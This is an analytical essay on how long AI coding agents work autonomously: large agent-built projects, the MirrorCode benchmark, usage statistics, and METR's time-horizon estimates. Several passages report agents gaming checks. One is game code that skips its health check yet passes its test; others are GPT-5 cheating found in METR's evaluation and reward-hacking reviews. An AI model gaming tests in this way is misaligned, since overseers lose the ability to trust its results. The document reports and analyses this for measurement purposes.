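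The Verge reported that Sonnet 4.5 wrote a chat program similar to Slack, about 11,000 lines long, in one 30-hour run. The companies' announcements didn't say how many such runs had failed, or how long a person would have needed for the same work. METR's estimates suggest that the models would have failed most tasks that take a person 30 hours. Assuming METR's average slope, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, would complete only about 11% of them.

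Longer projects followed in 2026, and their developers published much more about how they worked.

### How a run outlasts the model's memory

A run of several days produces far more text than a context window can hold. One remedy is compaction, which OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to do repeatedly within a single task. After many rounds, though, an agent may lose the reason for an early decision.

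Another remedy is to keep the project's memory in files. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, did this when he had a team of agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a processor. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a loop, a few lines long, that starts a new Claude Code session whenever the last one ends. Each session began with an empty context window, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed notes on the state of the project. Agents that got stuck on a bug often listed the approaches that had failed, which saved the next session from trying them again.

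The agents saved their work with git, a program that stores every version of a project's files. If a change breaks something, a later agent can find the change and undo it.

Git also stopped the 16 agents from doing the same work twice. To claim a task, an agent put a small text file in a shared folder, with a name such as parse_if_statement.txt. If two agents claimed the same task, git rejected the second claim and that agent had to choose another task. When an agent finished, it merged the other agents' changes into its own copy, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. No agent was in charge, and most took the next obvious problem.

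Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had trouble with a similar arrangement when it ran hundreds of agents. According to ZenML's *Scaling Multi-Agent Autonomous Coding Systems* (2026), the agents avoided risky work and delayed each other by claiming tasks. Cursor therefore introduced a hierarchy in which planning agents divide the project into tasks and worker agents carry them out, as Willison (2026) explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether the project is finished.

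The agents had to be able to tell whether they were making progress, so Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of their working environment. His test program printed only a few lines and wrote the details to a file, because long output would have filled the context window. Agents also can't keep track of time and could spend hours running tests, so he added a fast mode that ran only 1% or 10% of them. Each agent ran the same sample every time, so it could see when it had broken something, and the samples varied between agents so that together they still covered the whole project.

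### A web browser and a C compiler

Three projects from 2026 give a good idea of the scale that agents had reached:

| Project | Duration | Agents | Human input during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser (Cursor) | about a week | about 2,000 at peak | none |
| C compiler (Anthropic) | two weeks | 16 | better tests and checks |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | 11 days | dozens | occasional comments on priorities |

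Cursor's browser, FastRender, began as a personal experiment by the engineer Wilson Lin. He told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that a browser made a good test because it is very complex but well specified, and anyone can see how well it works. The agents had the official web standards in the project folder, and they could take screenshots of the pages they rendered and compare them with a correct image.

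After the first instruction, nobody could steer the system, and Wilson Lin could only stop it. The agents wrote more than a million lines of code, and the browser could display Wikipedia and CNN, though slowly. Lin recalled a peak of thousands of commits (saved versions) an hour. The project has nearly 30,000 commits, or about 180 an hour if all were made in one week, so the peak rate can't have lasted long.

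The system used a lot of computing power. A status screen from the interview shows that one group of agents, working on CSS (the language that controls how web pages look), had finished 232 tasks in 46 hours. The group had processed about 12.9 billion tokens of input, more than six times the input for the entire C compiler project.

The browser had large gaps. JavaScript, which many websites need, didn't work because an agent had switched it off while others were still building it. Another agent added an existing JavaScript engine rather than wait. The agents also used an existing library for some of the page layout, although the aim was to write a browser from scratch. Wilson Lin had never told them which parts to write themselves. He also let agents commit code with small errors, because requiring perfect commits would have slowed the system down. By his account, the errors didn't accumulate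 because agents usually fixed them within a few commits.

The compiler was a smaller project, and Carlini described its cost and defects more fully. His agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had no internet access. They wrote a 100,000-line compiler for just under $20,000. It could compile the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) for three types of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard collections.

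The work took nearly 2,000 sessions, so an average session cost about $10 and added about 50 lines to the final program. No single agent worked on the compiler for two weeks, and even if all 16 agents ran without a break for that time, the average session lasted less than three hours.

The compiler could not replace a real one. The programs it produced ran less efficiently than those from GCC, the standard open-source compiler, even with GCC's optimisations turned off. Its assembler and linker, which do the last steps of turning code into a working program, were still faulty, so Carlini's demonstration used GCC's. On ordinary PC processors, the code for one early stage of starting Linux must fit into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it called GCC for that stage. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations but only partly succeeded, because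 new features and repairs often broke something that had worked.

Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner concluded that because AI now automates writing code, designing software and caring for it over the long term matter more.

### A computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

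In the 1990s, Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor proved Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In August 2026, Anthropic set a team of agents to rewrite the proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The agents finished in eleven days. Anthropic says people sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the theorem.

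The finished proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the agents ran on an unreleased model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and produced about six billion tokens. Their plan had three main parts and closely followed Wiles's argument.

Mathematics of this kind is unusually easy to divide. Once agents agree on the exact statement of an intermediate theorem, one can prove it while another uses it. The harness stored statements and proofs in separate files, with a plain-language description of each theorem so that agents could find and reuse it. The agents checked one another's statements because a badly worded intermediate theorem could waste a lot of work. Such a mistake couldn't make the final result false, though, because Lean checks the whole chain of reasoning. Software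 has no comparable guarantee, since two parts can each pass their tests and still fail together.

### MirrorCode: rebuilding programs under fixed rules

Cursor and Anthropic chose these three projects themselves and decided when to publish. MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI and METR released in June 2026, tests similar work under the same rules for every model. An agent has to rebuild one of 25 existing programs without seeing its source code. The programs include bioinformatics tools, programming-language interpreters, and encryption and compression software.

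The agent gets the program's documentation, some example tests and a copy of the original that it can run on any input but not read. It has no internet access. A simple scaffold compacts the history when the context window fills up.

Epoch AI counts an attempt as a success only if its output is exactly right on all of the hundreds or thousands of tests. It hides about a third of the tests from the agent, so the agent can't pass by storing a table of known answers. The scorer runs the new program on a separate system that doesn't have the original, so the new program can't secretly call it. When Epoch AI explicitly told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

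At the launch, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Every model reliably rebuilt the small programs, but none rebuilt any of the largest. Failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and rebuilt only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

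The best-known result is for gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and estimates that a person without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best attempts passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, which is strictly a failure. The test they failed covered a rare case in a little-used command, so Epoch AI reasonably considers the program nearly perfect.

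How long a person would need for this task is much less certain than the result. Seventeen weeks is about three doublings more than two weeks, so if horizons double every 131 days, the uncertainty about this one task is equivalent to 13 months of progress. For the hardest programs, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates only that a person would need weeks to months.

In the longest run that Epoch AI describes, an agent worked on one of the largest programs for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600. This run must have failed the benchmark, since no model solved any of the largest programs. The 14-hour gotree run came closer to success.

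The current leaderboard is harder than the original set. It leaves out the small programs and tests the other 15 in two programming languages, one of them little used. Each attempt can use up to 10 billion tokens but must end within seven days, which would have cut the 19-day run short. Its scores therefore can't be compared with those from the launch.

Models may have seen the original programs in training, since most are public. Epoch AI tested for signs of memorisation and found none for several of the programs that models rebuilt. It did find signs for some programs that models failed to rebuild. Memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the results, but it could have helped.

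### Exact goals, known answers and missing failures

All these projects had unusually clear goals. An agent working on MirrorCode can settle any question about what its program should do by running the original. Carlini's agents could compare their compiler with GCC, and Lean can check whether a mathematical proof is valid. A company that wants a new billing system has nothing similar to check against, and often learns what it wants only after seeing a first version.

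Carlini warns that even with a clear goal, agents will solve the wrong problem if the tests aren't nearly perfect. Bau (2026) found an example in a JavaScript game written by a system called Xeophon. When a pet pony attacks a zombie, the program rolls dice, ignores the result, and removes the zombie without checking its remaining health. The code passed the test. A reviewer would have rejected it, but it was hard to find among the roughly 130,000 lines that the system had written in five weeks.

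The agents also had a lot of earlier work to draw on. Wiles had already proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and the web standards describe in detail how a browser should behave. C compilers are widely covered in textbooks and open-source code, which models are trained on, so an agent can use that material even without internet access. The projects are strong evidence that agents can carry out a huge amount of work when the method is already known, but weaker evidence about projects where someone first has to find an approach that works.

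Published successes are also weak evidence of success rates. A team that tries a project ten times, with a 20% chance of success each time, has an 89% chance of having at least one success to announce. Carlini, who disclosed more than most, had given the same project to earlier models. He reports that the first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and that Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test collections but could not compile any large real program. That comparison is better evidence of progress than the finished compiler alone, although one person ran it and kept improving the tests. MirrorCode is more informative about success rates because it also reports failures.

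The best models of late 2026 still fell short on less tidy work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models did Epoch AI's own tasks to the organisation's standard for an employee.

### Whether long projects are made of short ones

METR estimated the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at only about 12 hours, yet the agents that wrote the compiler did work that would take a person weeks or months. Part of the explanation is that the agents had an exact goal. Another possible explanation, which Cotra (2026) suggests in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, is that very long projects are mostly collections of shorter ones.

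Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues that longer tasks are easier to divide among several people. A one-hour task, such as finding the cause of a failed test, is very hard to share because each step depends on all the earlier ones. An eight-hour task, such as building a simple browser game, has separate parts, but whoever writes the rules soon needs to know how the graphics work. A month-long project is easier to share and may even benefit from a written plan that divides it up. Teams nearly always split projects that take years. If this pattern holds in general, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the work.

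An agent must succeed consistently to finish a long project. Suppose a six-month project splits into 12 tasks of 80 hours each, and an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at each. It would complete all 12 only 7% of the time. If a reliable test catches every failure and the agent can make up to three independent attempts at each task, the chance rises to 91%. In practice, repeated attempts often fail for the same reason, so the gain would be smaller. Still, the calculation shows why good tests are especially useful when work divides easily into tasks that can be retried separately.

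Cotra doubts that the split can ever be complete. People on a large project benefit from an intuitive understanding of the whole, which lists of tasks don't fully capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs this understanding might take two months. But she thinks the approach could work surprisingly well for many software projects, because agents are cheap and patient enough to do far more planning and documentation than a human team would.

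The compiler project supports both her argument and her doubts, because the agents did nearly all the programming but a person worked out how to divide the hardest part. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could take a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was effectively one huge test, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the kernel and the new compiler only a random selection of files. If the kernel then failed, the fault lay in that selection, so different agents could again look for different bugs. Finding pairs of files that worked separately but failed together took a further search.

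A reader of *The Epoch Brief* made the related objection that MirrorCode's programs are mostly collections of simple, independent functions. Gotree fits this description fairly well, since its commands average about 400 lines each. If the objection is right, a program that takes a person months may still contain few problems that take more than a day.

Two benchmarks from November 2026 test projects in which the parts depend on each other. *Multi-step SWE* (Zihao Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 chains of 5 to 15 requests, each a job of several hours. An agent had to start every step from the code it had written in the previous ones. The best model solved 18.5% of the chains, and 38 were not solved by any model. If a chain counts as solved only when every step succeeds, a success rate of about 84% per step would give a score of 18.5% on chains of ten. So even when someone else has divided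 the work, small failure rates and early design mistakes can ruin a long project. The tests may not reveal all the damage, since *SlopCodeBench* (2026) found that code quality problems accumulate as agents extend their own programs.

The other benchmark comes from Replit, a platform where people build software by giving an agent a series of requests. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) had agents build 17 web products through 241 requests in total, then tested only the finished products. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the checks, but at most 65% of their products worked completely. With 32 checks per product, if 2% of checks failed at random, 52% of products would pass them all.

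Projects that divide easily also make the time horizon harder to interpret. A METR colleague of Cotra's proposed measuring a task by how long it would take a large team instead of one person. The two times are similar for tasks of up to about 20 hours, but a team might finish a year of one person's work in weeks. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that horizons based on one person's time could therefore start to grow faster than exponentially. Reliability is also rising quickly on work whose parts depend on each other. Across three releases of one model family, the share of ViBench's public products that worked completely rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost of each product fell by more than half.

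## 2026: how long agents run in ordinary use

Most people who use a coding agent never let it work alone for a day. Half of all turns in Claude Code end within about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of the company's own usage records.

Anthropic timed each turn from when Claude Code began working until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. Anthropic could time whole turns because Claude Code is its own product. When customers build agents on its models, the company sees only separate requests and can't reliably link them into sessions. The researchers couldn't read the conversations for privacy reasons, so they had Claude classify them by difficulty, success and similar categories. The turn lengths don't depend on Claude's judgments.

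The median turn length stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. But the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. A typical session has about four turns, so if long turns are spread evenly across sessions, about one session in 250 contained a turn that long.

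The figure then fell to about 42 minutes. Anthropic suggests that people returning from the holidays brought narrower tasks than their hobby projects, and notes that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. New users can lower the figure even if nobody changes their habits. Suppose one turn in 1,000 lasts more than 45 minutes, and newcomers then add an equal number of turns, all short. Now only one turn in 2,000 lasts that long, and the 99.9th percentile falls. The user base was also growing in the autumn, so the rise among established users may have been steeper than the published one. The longest turns got longer again when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, according to Latent Space's *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study*.

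### Approving less, interrupting more

Claude Code asks users to approve actions manually by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and those with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic thinks this is because experienced users let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong, whereas users who approve every command have little reason to interrupt.

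That makes sense, but the most experienced users were also unusually heavy users, and they may have been more willing than most to let an agent run from the start. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day.

The agent also ends many turns itself. In 35% of these cases it stopped so the user could choose between approaches, and in 12% it needed a password or other access. It stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic trains Claude to stop for clarification when a task is ambiguous, which shortens turns without making the model less capable.

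Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, as judged by Claude. The intervention average covers sessions of every difficulty, so it doesn't measure how much help the hardest tasks still needed.

### Two outside records of Claude Code

Two other groups have timed Claude Code turns. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* (spring 2026) uses records from companies that track their engineering work with Jellyfish's software. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly 18,000 sessions with various coding agents, collected from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs.

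| Data | Period | Median turn | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | autumn 2025 to early 2026 | 45 seconds | over 45 minutes at the January peak |
| Jellyfish Research | spring 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues | February to September 2026 | 20 seconds | 55 minutes |

In all three sources, nearly all turns are short and a few are very long. The medians are closer than they look because Jellyfish Research counts turns in whole minutes, with a minimum of one. The populations are too different for the last column to show a trend over time.

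Jellyfish Research also found that agents spend much of their longest turns waiting. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. Another resumed every ten minutes to check on something and produced no output.

The longest 0.1% of turns produced 0.40 commits each on average, 20 times as many as turns below the 90th percentile. Jellyfish Research therefore calls long-running agents more productive, but they probably produced fewer commits per minute. If an ordinary turn lasts about a minute, 94 of them would produce nearly two commits, more than four times as many as one long turn.

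### Whether users hold the models back

Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Its main evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly. If the models' ability alone set the length of a turn, each new model should have produced a jump.

This is weak evidence, because a jump could easily be hidden. Users need time to find out what a new model can do, and Anthropic's chart shows a seven-day average for all models together. Jellyfish Research separated the models and found a jump. The 99.9th percentile for Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes soon after people began using it, compared with 70 to 100 minutes for Opus 4.6. The gain didn't last, and by late April the figure had settled near 90 minutes. Perhaps early adopters saved their most ambitious jobs for the new model.

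The results from Anthropic's staff don't establish an overhang either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 both came out between August and December, and better models would have led to more success and fewer interventions even if the models' ability had been the limit.

The open-source sessions give some reason to think that users intervene because they need to. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in roughly 4 to 5% of turns and responded to about 46% of turns with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. Only 59% of the code that agents produced made it into the users' commits. An agent whose work needs correcting that often would probably do badly if left alone for much longer. But many of these developers were what the researchers call "expert nitpickers", who know exactly what they want and correct the agent until they get it, so some of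 their objections were probably matters of taste.

The two studies also differ on whether Claude Code or the user stops the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. In the open-source sessions, it asked in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Different users or a different definition of a clarifying question could explain the discrepancy.

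Some overhang seems likely to me, in the narrow sense that many people keep approving every action out of habit or because it is the default. But we can't measure its size from turn lengths. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would randomly assign similar tasks to closer or looser supervision, with the same model, and compare the finished work.

### Faster models and uncounted runs

Turn length can also miss real growth in what agents do alone. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Opus 4.6 that produces text 2.5 times as quickly. A 45-minute turn spent entirely on writing text would take 18 minutes in fast mode and look less autonomous. Subagents, which work on parts of a job at the same time, also shorten turns.

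The February study also counted only interactive sessions, leaving out agents that scripts start without a person present. A loop like Carlini's, which restarted Claude Code whenever a session ended, would probably not appear in its data. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a June study of about 400,000 interactive sessions, also excluded non-interactive use, which it describes as "a substantial share of activity". The most independent agents may therefore be missing from the statistics.

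The June study counts actions per prompt instead of minutes, so its results don't depend on how fast the agent works. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command. Users whom Claude rated as novices at their task got about five actions per prompt, and experts got about 12. Much of that gap comes from differences in the work. After adjusting for the kind of task, its value, the model and other factors, Anthropic found 9% more actions for each step on its five-point scale of expertise, or about 41% more at the top of the scale than at the bottom.

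### The size of what Codex users ask for

OpenAI has published a measure closer to METR's, because it estimates how long a person would need for each request. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) looked at a random 0.1% of individual Codex users who had let OpenAI train on their data. In May 2026, 70.2% of them made at least one request that would take an experienced person over an hour, up from 35.4% in December 2025. The share who made at least one request that would take such a person over eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

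A small language model, gpt-5-mini, estimated the hours by reading the conversations and judging how much hands-on work an experienced person would need without AI, excluding time spent waiting for builds or approvals. The researchers tested it on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers. So it can tell harder problems from easier ones, but self-contained contest puzzles are a poor test of whether an "eight-hour" software job would take eight hours. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) calls the figures "directional rather than exact".

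METR tried a similar approach on coding transcripts. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) warns that such estimates are difficult even for people with full context. METR told its model to leave out failed tasks and fixes to trivial bugs the agent had introduced, whereas OpenAI's percentages count what users asked for, whether or not Codex did it.

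These figures are also shares of users, not requests, and a person who uses Codex more has more chances to make one big request. If a share p of requests takes over an hour, someone who makes n requests has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of making at least one that long. With p at 2%, that chance is 36% for 22 requests and 70% for 60. The whole rise in the one-hour figure could therefore have come from users making nearly three times as many requests, with no change in the size of those requests. The rise in the eight-hour figure would have required about 14 times as many. That seems unlikely, so very large requests probably did become more common, unless the model's estimates drifted upwards as Codex's transcripts changed.

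### More agents at once

The total time that agents work for one person can grow without any turn getting longer, because that person can run several agents at once. In the week of June 2026 that Johnston and colleagues examined, 64% of individual Codex users never had two agents working at the same time, compared with 11% of OpenAI's own workers.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. For a 40-hour week, that comes to 240 agent hours. A week has only 168 hours, so the average employee must have had more than one agent running for part of the time.

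People struggle to keep up with their agents. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents waiting for a person caused 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at the company. This supports a different version of Anthropic's overhang, in which people hold agents back because they can't attend to them all, even if they would trust them with more.

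### A 45-minute turn and a five-hour horizon

METR estimated Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at nearly five hours, but in the same winter only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. These figures are compatible because the time horizon is based on how long tasks take human experts, while turn length is how long the agent runs.

A five-hour task can fit into a 45-minute turn, like the invented billing job that took the agent 40 minutes. In METR's tests, nobody answers questions or interrupts, so the agent has to do the whole task in one go. A developer might split the same job into ten four-minute turns and check the result after each one, and none of those turns would come near the 99.9th percentile. Checking that often is sensible if the agent fails half of such jobs.

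Most requests are also far smaller than the largest task a model could do. In the open-source sessions, explaining existing code was the most common specific request, at 18% of prompts, and routine git work made up another 13%. The median turn could easily stay at 45 seconds even if the time horizon doubled, because people would still make small requests like these.

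## Spring 2026: the best models outgrow the task suite

On 20 February 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, nearly three times that of Opus 4.5, released less than three months earlier. Two weeks later, METR corrected the slope error that had inflated the horizons of strong models, and its estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to 12 hours. Cotra gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, and the upper end is more than twice as long as the longest task in the suite.

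On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite. METR lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a horizon. It has since built a successor suite, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents newer measurements.

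When most benchmarks saturate, scores bunch up below a ceiling. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a general knowledge test on which the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. A time horizon has no ceiling, so when a model starts to solve the hardest tasks, the estimate keeps rising and its interval widens.

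Longer tasks would fix this, but timing programmers on them is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Several attempts per task would multiply that cost, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part.

### Why the crossing point came loose

METR can locate a model's 50% point precisely only if the suite has plenty of tasks that the model usually fails. The suite has few such tasks for Opus 4.6. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least sometimes, including four it solved reliably.

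The longest tasks in the suite are about 30 hours long. At that length, the curve for Opus 4.6 predicts a success rate of about 37%, compared with about 11% on the original curve for GPT-5. METR therefore never observed Opus 4.6 on tasks that were clearly too long for it.

This also explains why the interval is so lopsided. METR calculates it by repeatedly drawing tasks at random from the suite and refitting the curve. Some draws contain hardly any of the tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, so the curve stays above 50% far beyond 30 hours. No draw can lower the horizon as much, because the suite has many shorter tasks that the model solves.

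With so little evidence from long tasks, even results on very short ones affect the estimate. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that should be trivial for it, and the fitting method heavily penalises a curve that assigns those failures a low probability. The penalty for a failure assigned a one-in-a-thousand chance is three times the penalty for one assigned a one-in-ten chance. A few failures on easy tasks therefore flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon.

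METR tested this by counting every task under 15 minutes as solved by Opus 4.6. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

METR also tried other reasonable ways to do the calculation. The table shows the estimates several of them give for the same model from the same test results.

| Calculation | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
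| First published estimate | about 14.5 hours |
| After the slope correction | 12 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 hours |
| One common slope for all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Rough correction for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the rough correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The common slope deserves some weight because it best predicted results on tasks that METR had left out of the fit. The lowest value in the table is close to the bottom of the published interval, so the interval represented the uncertainty fairly. But METR's alternatives mostly give lower estimates for recent models, so the "12 hours" figure is probably somewhat too high for this suite.

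### What one or two tasks can do

METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate of 14.5 hours to eight or 20.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. The 50% and 80% horizons of Opus 4.6 imply a slope β of about 0.41, compared with 0.56 for GPT-5. If the model's success rate on tasks near the crossing point rises from 50% to 60%, the horizon grows by

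ln(0.6 / 0.4) / 0.41 ≈ 1 doubling

Solving two more tasks out of 19 raises the success rate by about ten percentage points, which could move the estimate from 12 hours to 24. In the real fit, results on shorter tasks reduce this effect, though an extra success on a long task can also flatten the slope, which increases the effect.

METR found a real example when it compared Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 on the public tasks. Most of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine learning research problems. On four of these, the average success rate rose from 25% to 97%. One of the four involves training a small chat model, which Opus 4.6 did in every run and Opus 4.5 never did. Removing the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40% but hardly changes the horizons of most models.

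Public tasks can leak into training data, so METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained on any of them, and Anthropic said it had not. METR's simple checks also found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised RE-Bench. The goal of the tasks is to get the best possible score on some measure, such as speed, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at such optimisation in general. METR suspects the jump mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

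That seems right, but it doesn't rule out training on similar problems. *How to game the METR plot* warned in December 2025 that success on the RE-Bench tasks, through luck or overfitting, could raise the horizon a lot. If Opus 4.6 improved mainly at optimisation, the gain was real, but "twelve hours of software work" describes it too broadly.

### How long the long tasks really are

METR estimated the lengths of most of its long tasks, and errors in those estimates mainly affect the strongest models.

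Random errors would be a problem even if METR guessed too high as often as too low. Suppose twenty tasks each take eight hours, but METR's guesses range from two hours to 32. The tasks labelled "32 hours" are all overestimates, so a model that can do eight-hour work will solve many of them and appear to have a much longer horizon. This is why METR suspects that its longest labels are too high.

METR can't remove the errors already in its task lengths, so it estimated their effect by adding more. It multiplied the task lengths by random factors, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to a suite without errors. This rough correction, shown in the table, lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%. METR warns that the true reduction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. In its simulations, doubling the noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

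A simpler check changed the results less. When METR treated every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task, the horizons of recent models fell by only 10 to 15%, and some remained above eight hours. A few extremely high estimates of task length therefore can't be the main reason for the long horizons.

Leaving out failed human attempts, by contrast, makes tasks look shorter. In METR's note on limitations, Kwa defends this choice, arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

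In a forum post from late November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated that taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28 to 47%, which would put a 12-hour horizon at 15 to 18 hours. That increase could offset most of METR's correction for noise, although the two adjustments come from separate analyses and might not combine this simply.

Which people METR happened to hire matters more. If the whole group were faster or slower than average by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Opus 4.6, the range would be about 5 to 28 hours. METR leaves uncertainty in the human times out of its published intervals. ErnestScribbler found that including the random part of this uncertainty widened the intervals by 14%. The increase is modest because the choice of tasks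 already causes so much uncertainty.

### Cheating and token limits

METR has to decide which successes to count. Each model attempts each task six times, for about a thousand runs in total, and METR uses language models, keywords and manual checks to search the transcripts for reward hacking. Several people then review the suspicious runs and rescore them where necessary.

Checking for cheating is a substantial part of the work. According to METR's progress report, an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning during its evaluation found many cases of cheating. The measured horizon comes out too long if reviewers count a cheat as a success, and too short if they reject a legitimate shortcut. On a long task, either mistake can have the large effects that Becker described.

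Optimisation tasks make the decision harder. An agent that has to make a program as fast as possible should look for unexpected shortcuts, so reviewers must decide which ones defeat the purpose of the task. METR judged that Opus 4.6's high scores on RE-Bench seemed legitimate. The horizon alone doesn't show how many such decisions went into it.

Token budgets, by contrast, usually lower the estimate. Each run has a limit on tokens and time, so an agent can fail a task it could have completed with more of either. METR first tries the model on a small separate set of tasks to choose a suitable scaffold, and later checks whether the budget was large enough. The extra tokens METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max brought only modest gains, so the limits probably had little effect on estimates in late 2025. They could matter more on tasks that take people weeks, since an agent may use billions of tokens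 on a MirrorCode program.

### Two-minute tasks and half-hour tasks

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by UC Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), tests this assumption using 26 models' results on METR's 228 tasks.

They gave each model an ability α and each task a difficulty θ, so that the model's probability p of solving the task follows

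ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

This is standard item response theory. The difficulty depends on the human time t:

θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

In METR's method, f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data, and required only that it never slope downwards. All the models share one curve. The two effects allow a task, or a family of similar tasks, to be easier or harder than expected for its length.

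The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A typical half-hour task was barely harder for the models than a typical two-minute task. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

To check that the bend wasn't a quirk of their method, Nguyen and Fithian fitted the curves to some task families and predicted results on others. The flexible curve predicted better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and some of these models' new horizon estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The two curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the new method doesn't settle whether Opus 4.6 has a horizon of eight hours or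 20.

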